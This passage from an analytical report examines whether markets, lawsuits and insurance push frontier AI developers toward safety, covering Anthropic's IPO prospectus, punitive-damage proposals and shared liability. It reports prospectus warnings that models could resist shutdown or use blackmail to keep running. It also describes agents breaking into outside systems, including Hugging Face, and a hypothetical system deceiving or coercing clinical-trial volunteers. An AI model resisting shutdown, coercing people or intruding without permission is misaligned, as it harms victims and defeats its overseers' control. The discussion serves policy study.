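Price also matters to customers. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Some customers evidently pay much more for Claude, but the figures don't show how much of that is for its safety and how much is for its skill at writing code. The speed of the shift suggests that many customers can switch models within months, so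 they could leave a developer for being slow as easily as for being careless.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages deal with risk factors, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI.

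The length of Anthropic's risk list is weak evidence of how seriously anyone takes the dangers. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Much of Anthropic's list is ordinary, such as losing key staff, depending on chips from Taiwan and running short of computing power. More unusually, Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models could resist being shut down, resort to blackmail to keep themselves running, or enter other companies' computer systems without permission.

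A commentary on the blog thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI with human intentions as a prosaic problem. It argues that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and so understated both the danger and what it would sacrifice to reduce it. Other readers found the same warnings shocking, so it is hard to know what the average investor took from them.

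#### Safety spending

In the September draft, Anthropic repeated Amodei's argument that the market would reward safe and reliable systems, but it now presented this as a belief and said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and explained that the work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It did not disclose how much it was spending on safety.

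Earlier in September, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That week may not be typical, and the figure leaves out salaries, which may make up a larger part of safety work than of training. In Gan's model, developers in an all-out race devote about 9% of their research computing power to safety. If the categories match, Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, devoted a smaller share to safety that week than the racing developers in the model.

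#### Slowing down alone

Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a related warning that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, and that Anthropic's own precautions might then leave some risks in place. The two warnings describe the problem in the race models from one competitor's side.

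According to thezvi, Anthropic promised in the filing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but made any broader slowdown conditional on the whole industry joining in. Its central plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A shareholder who believed the prospectus would therefore want Anthropic to speed up, or at least keep up with its competitors.

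Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, taking as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company may hold back a model that fails its tests and still develop the next one as fast as it can. But Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough, while its revenue depends on the next release.

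#### Losses shared with rivals

In the filing, Anthropic doubted that it could buy enough insurance for a catastrophe. It said that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might not have the capacity or expertise to cover one.

It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. Sharing the damage in this way weakens the market's penalty for carelessness. Suppose an incident at one of three equally large developers costs the industry $30 billion in sales, and customers blame all three equally. The company responsible loses only $10 billion, and the other two lose the rest. Each developer therefore has too little incentive to prevent its own incidents, and would benefit from rules that bind the others.

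### The sale

Investors bought the shares eagerly. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, then increased the offering to 980 million at $83, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon agreed to invest another $26 billion through a private placement.

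Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That close valued the company at about $1.27 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.75 trillion including options and similar claims. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 2.25% the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. The economist Mohamed El-Erian thought investors were selling other shares to make room for Anthropic's.

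Investors had valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in mid-August, but at only about $1.5 trillion by the time it filed for its listing. Yeni Şafak links the fall to slower growth, collapsing prices for AI services and the chance that competing models would become interchangeable. Over roughly the same months, the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, so safety worries may also have contributed. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, thought investors should care about "model misbehavior" mainly because it might prevent AI companies from growing.

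PitchBook, a financial data company, had estimated that each share was worth $79. It expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as early shareholders become free to sell in stages. The debut was also too early to show how shareholders would react if Anthropic delayed an important model for safety reasons.

### What the share price can reveal

The sale shows that a company can warn of human extinction and still raise a record sum on better terms than it first asked for. Investors funded the developer that described the danger most openly, but their reasons are harder to determine.

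Some may have discounted the warnings as legal routine. Others may have read them carefully and thought the danger remote. A third possibility is that some investors believed the warnings and paid the same price anyway, because a share price cannot reflect a loss that would destroy everything else too. Let V be the value of Anthropic's shares if no catastrophe happens, W the value of a fund of other companies' shares, and p the probability of a catastrophe that wipes out both. An investor choosing between them compares

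(1 − p)V with (1 − p)W.

The factor (1 − p) appears on both sides, so someone who puts p at 30% will make the same choice as someone who puts it at zero, if they agree about everything else. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's bonds and shares, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Fear of extinction could still lower all prices at once by leading people to spend their savings, but that would not make one developer's shares cheaper than another's.

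Selling the shares would not protect a small investor from the catastrophe either, because the sale would hardly change what Anthropic builds. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in a similar position. They keep racing because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part.

Smaller disasters could ruin Anthropic and leave other investments intact, but even their risk would be hard to detect in the share price. If investors thought there was a 5% chance of an incident that would bankrupt the company, the price should be about 5%, or $5 a share, lower. On the first day alone, the shares traded between $92.72 and $115.10, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, and the closing price was $18 above PitchBook's estimate. With differences this large, the price could easily include a $5 discount for danger that nobody could identify.

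Shareholders also lose at most what they paid for their shares. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.75 trillion could not pay for most of it, and the unpaid part would not affect the share price. Being judgment-proof in this way therefore shields a company from pressure by investors as well as by courts.

### Who controls the company

Shareholders can influence a company by voting or by selling their shares, but voting gives Anthropic's outside shareholders little influence. The shares sold to the public, called Class A, carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by industrial partners, normally carry none. A single Class F share gives the co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

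The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds Class T shares that let it elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, described it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The strong demand in November makes a large discount look unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

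These arrangements protect the founders if they forgo profit, because shareholders angry about a delayed model could not outvote them or install a new board. Shareholders who wanted more caution could not force a slowdown either. The market's influence over Anthropic's pace therefore depends largely on how the founders respond to it.

The trust is a weaker check than its power over the board suggests. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. According to thezvi, the rules in the prospectus allow the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough of the founders have left. Thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body with no particular focus on AI safety. That is one blogger's opinion, but the voting rules at least indicate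 that the trust cannot easily stop the founders if the employees support them.

Voting control also does not remove the financial pressure to keep up. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and the total could nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts are included. At the pace of its third-quarter sales, $417 billion is about six years of revenue. Anthropic must pay most of these bills however its business performs, while its customers pay mainly for what they use, so a long pause would reduce its revenue but leave most of the bills due.

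Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale and private placement were due to bring in about $105 billion more before fees. That money could pay for a delay, or for more computing power, which is what Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, expects. If Anthropic later needs to raise more, investors will regain some influence, and Anthropic has told them in its prospectus that its business depends on staying at the frontier.

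### Sales and share prices after incidents

Customers may respond more sharply to an actual incident than to a warning. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so the third quarter of that year provides a rough test. If safety strongly affected sales, customers would probably have moved from OpenAI to a competitor with a reputation for caution, most obviously Anthropic.

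Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to about $16.96 billion, but this was slower than the second quarter's 145% growth, and thezvi reports that the company struggled compared with OpenAI. The commentary attributes this to the quality of the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's new Astra model impressed them, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention. OpenAI had also cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July. None of these explanations involves customers avoiding the company whose agents had attacked somebody else.

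This is weak evidence, because a large price cut and a strong new model could have hidden a loss of trust, and OpenAI might have done even better without the attack. Anthropic had also told investors that an incident at any developer could hurt the whole industry. If this one did, Anthropic would have gained few customers from OpenAI's trouble. The quarter does suggest that a better and cheaper product outweighed any penalty.

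The complaint about data retention illustrates the difference between customers and bystanders. A business that sends confidential documents to a model may switch to another provider if it dislikes the terms, but the victims of a break-in by someone else's agent don't have that option.

Share prices could eventually provide a better measure. Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news costs a company. They predict how far its shares would have moved with the rest of the market that day and attribute any difference from the actual move to the news. Suppose Anthropic disclosed a serious incident and its shares fell by 6% on a day when the market fell by 2%. If its shares usually moved in step with the market, the incident would account for four percentage points of the fall, or about $51 billion at the first day's closing value. One could then compare that loss with the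 harm to the victims to see how much of the harm the company was bearing.

If rivals' shares rose in response, investors would be expecting customers to switch to safer competitors, and the market would be rewarding caution. If rivals' shares fell too, investors would be expecting the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic described. Such a study was hardly possible for the leading developers until November 2026, because Google's share price depends heavily on advertising and cloud computing, SpaceX has businesses far from AI, and OpenAI had no listed shares. Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI, so its shares should respond much more clearly.

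OpenAI has delayed its listing and now expects it in 2027. The Los Angeles Times links the delay to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. If safety was the main reason, the prospect of facing public investors affected OpenAI's plans, though it delayed a share sale rather than the development of a model.

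## Making developers pay through lawsuits

Investors worry about harm to strangers mainly when it could cost the company money, most obviously through lawsuits. In the United States, tort law lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and medical mistakes. State judges have built up its rules case by case, and legislatures can change them. The rules already apply to AI developers, so victims can sue without a special AI law.

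### What a victim has to prove

Most victims would claim negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused their injury, and how much the injury cost them.

The duty of reasonable care is easy to establish when someone suffers physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes this duty to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract, so bystanders can sue as well as customers. The duty is narrower for other kinds of harm, such as emotional distress. The law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that courts should widen it so that victims can also recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious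 human wrongdoer would.

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less than reasonable care. Courts look closely at what the rest of the industry does, but a company can follow industry custom and still be in breach. That matters in a race, because if every company cuts its testing, light testing becomes the custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

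The victim must still name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the usual testing before releasing a model, and someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Causation can be as hard to prove as carelessness. Someone who loses a bank login to an AI-assisted thief may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose model it was. The injury must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes a driver who cuts off another car and delays it by 30 seconds. If a third vehicle then hits that car two miles down the road, the first driver does not have to pay, although the crash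 would not have happened without the delay. In AI cases, whether an injury counts as foreseeable will depend largely on how broadly courts define the danger, because developers openly predict that misaligned systems could hurt people, but hardly anyone can predict exactly how.

Compensatory damages aim to make up for the victim's loss, but in almost every state they exclude the value of a life to the person who lost it. When someone dies, the estate can sue only for losses before the death, and relatives can sue only for what they themselves lose by it. Read literally, these rules would award nothing for a quick and painless human extinction. Weil doubts that a court would rule that way, but a developer that estimates its liability from past awards will still give deaths too little weight.

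### When a user or an agent does the harm

A developer may blame the harm on the person who misused its model. Courts increasingly accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and the industry's own warnings make misuse easier to foresee. A company like Anthropic, which told investors that its models could enter other companies' computers without permission, would struggle to argue that such a break-in was unforeseeable. Still, some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable crimes, partly because the courts thought such suits socially undesirable. Outcomes in AI cases could also vary by state.

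If an AI agent does wrong on its own initiative, like the phishing agent that Weil imagines, there may be no human culprit. The victims would have to show what the developer should have done differently, even though developers themselves understand these systems poorly. Ramakrishnan proposes a shortcut adapted from the law on defective products. He would let victims take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

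Often one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells it. In most states, a victim can collect the full sum from any liable company, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Victims will pursue the richest company, which will often be the frontier developer.

Victims could also sue under product liability, though it is less strict than its reputation suggests. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, and a system the developer uses only internally is not for sale. The strictest rules cover products that depart from their specifications, such as a model shipped with the wrong weights. When the design is at fault, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to build a safer system, showing that is no easier than proving negligence.

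### Paying without fault

Under Weil's proposal, victims would not have to show which precaution a developer failed to take. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the harm that results however careful they were, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals the same way.

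Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since only a few companies develop it and the risks might be unusually large. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to hold makers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Weil considers adding frontier AI to the list a modest change, though he does not expect courts to do it by default.

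Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes more account of an activity's benefits to others. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer could collect $3 billion, and would cause $4 billion of harm that no known precaution could prevent. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release it. Weil (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024) replies that governments should reward benefits to others directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for the harm. Subsidies would be better targeted, but they would work only if they roughly matched those benefits.

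### More harm than a company can pay for

Neither rule fully deters a developer when the harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion, about Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, causes $5 trillion of harm. It can lose at most $1.3 trillion, or 26% of the harm, and other people bear the rest. Even 26% overstates what it could pay, because much of a company's market value is expected profits that a catastrophe would probably wipe out.

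The shortfall weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. A precaution that lowers the probability of this catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is worth $50 million to society but only $13 million to the developer, so the developer will not spend $20 million on it. It has even less reason to limit the damage, since halving the harm to $2.5 trillion would still leave it bankrupt and save it nothing.

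A larger disaster might leave no functioning court to sue in. Even when a company could pay, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable.

### Charging the catastrophe to a smaller accident

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still can. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation when an AI system causes a smaller accident that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster. He imagines a system that is running a clinical trial and struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. If the drug makes them ill, they can sue. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage.

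Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that does $10 million of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $50 million. But the developer pays only if the accident happens, so the punitive award must be 100 times as large, or $5 billion, which is 500 times the compensation for the accident itself.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for the punitive damages due to one plaintiff:

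S = N · (c/C) · (e/E).

Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, c is the plaintiff's compensation, and C is the total compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. The variable e measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E is the average of e for all compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, e is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, e is 0.2. In the example, N is $50 million, c is $10 million and C is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If e equals E, the formula gives $5 billion.

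Weil's figures for the clinical trial are lower than this method implies. He supposes that 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He sets punitive damages at $2 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe. This is correct if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. If its probability was 1%, the developer would expect to pay only $20 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $200 billion to cover the full risk. Weil defines C as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which leads to the lower award.

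The method also needs enough smaller accidents, or "warning shots". If 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award that a developer or its insurer could pay. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. At that limit, covering a $5 trillion catastrophe would require at least 500 warning shots.

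A developer could even escape punitive damages by building a more dangerous system, one that behaves well until it can do great damage. Under the formula, preventing some small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe does not lower the expected punitive damages, because the developer pays more for each remaining accident. But if it prevents all the small accidents, it pays no punitive damages. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that small accidents do happen, but not that similar accidents would come before a catastrophe.

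### The Supreme Court's limit

A punitive award of 500 times the compensation would probably be unconstitutional. In the leading U.S. Supreme Court case, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then returned a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's courts ordered the insurer to pay him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award as excessive, saying that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, and that the limit could be lower when the compensation was already substantial.

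Limiting the $5 billion award in the example to nine times the compensation would shrink it to $90 million. Since the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the developer would treat the catastrophe as a cost of $0.9 million instead of $50 million. In *State Farm* itself, the Court thought punitive damages should probably be about equal to the compensation, which would reduce the cost to $100,000.

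The ruling also conflicts with some of Weil's reasoning. Utah's highest court had relied partly on testimony that, because the insurer acted secretively, it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Economists make a similar argument for punitive damages, that an injurer who seldom has to pay should pay more each time. The Supreme Court did not accept this as a reason for so large an award. It also said that courts may not use a case to judge other people's hypothetical claims, and nearly all the victims of an unrealised catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff. The Court did allow for "potential harm" to the plaintiff, but one participant in a clinical trial would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a worldwide disaster.

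Weil acknowledges both the limit on ratios and a long-standing rule that reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in AI cases. He answers that some precedents support high multiples, and that the awards he proposes serve the central purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone does not deter enough. He told AXRP that legislation might also meet the Court's requirement of fair notice, since developers would know beforehand what they could owe.

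Besides requiring fair notice, the Supreme Court forbids grossly excessive punitive awards. A statute could help with this limit too by setting a civil penalty in proportion to the catastrophic risk, because courts compare punitive awards with the penalties available for similar conduct. In *State Farm*, the most comparable penalty was a $10,000 fine. Even with such a statute, courts might not uphold punitive damages 500 times as large as compensatory damages.

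### Centrepiece or supplement

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation exists, then support that regulation. Tort law can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But lawsuits can take years, and most viable claims settle before a judge has clarified the law. Liability's effect also depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies most confident that their models are safe will release them most eagerly, whether or not that confidence is justified.

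Weil says liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the externality. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so regulators cannot just prescribe the right precautions. Strict liability would reward developers for finding new ones. One objection is that juries cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators must estimate it too, at least implicitly, and must do so before the system has failed, whereas a jury knows how it failed.

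Weil largely concedes that courts are slow. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, and to require liability insurance for companies that underrate their own risks. This narrows the disagreement, because the version of liability he thinks would work needs legislation almost as much as regulation does.

Ramakrishnan's newer article also objects that liability gives developers, who know the most about their models, a reason not to look for dangers, because victims could use the resulting evidence against them. Strict liability removes part of this problem, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. But Weil's punitive damages depend on the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated from what the developer knew or should have known. An internal report of a serious danger could add billions to the award, so developers would again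 have a reason not to look unless courts were good at working out what they should have known. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check that developers are investigating the risks.

Even Weil does not think liability would lead developers to fund all the safety research that society needs. A safety technique is a public good because one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep secret. Suppose a technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected damages. It is worth $200 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Higher damages would make some such projects worthwhile for a single company, but each developer would still ignore the benefit to the others. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) suggests filling the gap with prizes, other public subsidies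 and private philanthropy.

### Making rivals pay for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes addressing the judgment-proof problem by making competitors cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay. He borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims owed by a failed member. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was.

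If the developer worth $1.3 trillion that causes $5 trillion of harm has four rivals worth $500 billion each, and they must cover the harm it cannot pay for, they can add up to $2 trillion. The industry then bears 66% of the harm instead of 26%. This probably overstates the improvement, because a catastrophe at one AI company would reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay.

Each rival could now lose $500 billion through another company's mistake. If the annual chance of this is 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, which would justify a great deal of monitoring. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only $5 million a year. Friedman expects companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits and by sharing alignment tools. A technique that made a competitor safer would also protect the company that shared it. He proposes an explicit exemption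 from antitrust law to remove doubt about such agreements.

Monitoring could be especially useful in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy can stop companies from pacing themselves, because a developer can build a lead before its rivals notice. Shared liability would give those rivals a financial reason to insist on inspections. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger whenever a competitor was ahead, so independent auditors would probably be more credible.

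A company might take more risks if others had to pay for its failures. Friedman's main safeguard against this is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own resources, so that company stands to lose as much as it does now. His formula for dividing the bill is a weaker safeguard. He suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these reflect a developer's size more than its caution, so a large, cautious company could owe more than a small, reckless one.

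### Liability and the pace of a race

Negligence liability does little to slow developers down, because courts are unlikely to ask whether a company should have waited. Strict liability could give developers a reason to delay a release until better safety tools are available. Weil told AXRP that he wants a developer to delay in this way if it thinks a release carries even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction.

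But liability does not remove the reward for being first. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in six months adds $2 billion of expected harm. Waiting would cost the developer $5 billion in profit, of which $4 billion would go to a rival. If only profits and harm count, waiting costs society $1 billion and avoids $2 billion of harm, so it is better overall. But the developer would save only $2 billion in damages by giving up $5 billion in profit, so it releases the model now, even under full strict liability. It would wait only if the extra harm exceeded $5 billion. Strict liability can therefore slow a race when the expected harm is large compared with the profit from being first, but some delays that would benefit society remain unprofitable for the developer.

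In the race that Gan models, a catastrophe wipes out the developer before it can pay any damages. Weil's punitive damages would avoid this problem because a court would award them after a smaller accident, while the developer still had money to pay. But a lawsuit may take longer than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model. In that case, punitive damages would affect developers' decisions only if they expected an award before any court had made one.

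Liability also applies to rivals, at least if they have assets where the victims live, which makes it fairer than leaving one company to hold back alone. But a developer that faces a demanding liability law could move to another country, and foreign judgments can be hard to enforce. Weil suggests treaties under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, though he doubts this is feasible. He also thinks liability would have little influence on governments, which have some immunity from suits and respond more to politics than to costs. If a state took over its leading developers to win a race, the threat of damages would lose most of its deterrent effect.

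Tort law doesn't cover some of the harm from racing. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI may respond by rushing out a system that injures someone. Weil thinks the victims could not plausibly sue Meta, even though its decision contributed to the risk. The central problem in the race models is that each developer pressures the others to hurry, and courts are unlikely to make developers pay for that pressure.

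### The lawsuits so far

The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models mostly concerns chatbots and their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle it and similar cases in other states.

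Settlements can compensate families and encourage companies to change their products, but they leave the legal questions open. The *Garcia* case ended without a trial on whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Ramakrishnan also lists two California suits against OpenAI, *Raine* (August 2025) and *Shamblin* (November 2025). In cases like these, the injured person was using the product, so the developer already had some commercial reason to prevent the harm. They are less useful for predicting how courts would treat bystanders.

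The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 raise that question more directly. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which would make causation easier to prove than in most AI cases. The attack also resembles an example van der Merwe and colleagues gave two years earlier, in which a computer worm created during testing escapes through a flaw in the developer's containment. They thought a developer could plausibly be liable for failing to guard against this. A victim would still have to show that better containment was reasonable and would have prevented the harm. It might also recover little if it lost only time and money, without property damage.

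Weil's punitive damages are well suited to an attack of this kind, since an agent that breaks into one company's computers might have broken into something more dangerous. Under existing law, though, the victim would have to prove malice or recklessness. A business that depends on the developer may also prefer to settle privately.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and restricting such suits. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill would settle one question that *Garcia* left open, but victims would often still need to identify a safer design. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since drafted another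 bill to make it easier to sue developers.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain information about those systems. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution about such conditional protections. Once a developer meets the conditions, it has less reason to do anything more, and the practices Congress writes into the conditions could soon be out of date.

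Bills that limit lawsuits have historically fared better than bills that make suing easier. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that several state lawmakers he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. A federal safety law could also weaken liability by accident, because judges sometimes conclude that federal rules displace state tort law even when Congress did not say so. Weil therefore wants any such law to include a savings clause stating that victims keep their right to sue.

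## Compulsory insurance

A developer has little reason to worry about lawsuits if it expects to escape them or to go bankrupt before it has to pay. An insurer would charge it a premium every year. If careless developers were charged more, caution would save them money long before any accident. Weil wants the law to require companies that underrate their own risks to carry this insurance. Others hope that insurers could do part of a regulator's job.

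### How an insurer can regulate

Insured people tend to take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making clients pay the first part of each loss, inspecting them, charging riskier ones more, and refusing to cover the riskiest. They also demand precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require clients to protect their accounts with more than a password. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as car insurers did when they campaigned for compulsory airbags.

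In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that companies cause less harm with insurance than without it. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the article. The evidence he collects is mixed. Insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies more careless about frequent minor pollution.

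Many of the companies that most need insurance would not buy it voluntarily. A company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay anyway, and overconfident managers buy too little cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, adds that compulsory cover keeps premiums down, since the safest companies cannot drop out and leave the insurer with the dangerous ones.

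### How it can fail

Premiums encourage developers to take care only if careful developers pay less. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can tell how risky each developer's technology is relative to others'. Insurers may have to rely on cruder measures, such as the size of a company's operations. A developer that doubled its safety testing would then pay the same premium as before, and the policy would cover some of the damages it would otherwise have to pay itself. Trout replies that crude premiums still make risky business more expensive, which should lead companies to do less of it, even if they do it no more carefully.

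Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about their clients. Under negligence rules, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do. Strict liability gives insurers fewer opportunities to reduce claims without reducing harm, which is why Trout thinks it works better with insurance.

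Competition between insurers can make matters worse. In a new market, they may charge too little to win customers and collect data on claims. An insurer that spends money making a client safer may also lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because the risk has fallen.

Some losses are hard to insure. Insurers normally rely on covering many separate risks, only a few of which lead to claims in any one year, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so one error could lead to claims from many of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

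Insurers have little data on rare disasters. Trout finds that they price such risks fairly well after recognising them, but badly before that. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

### What developers can buy

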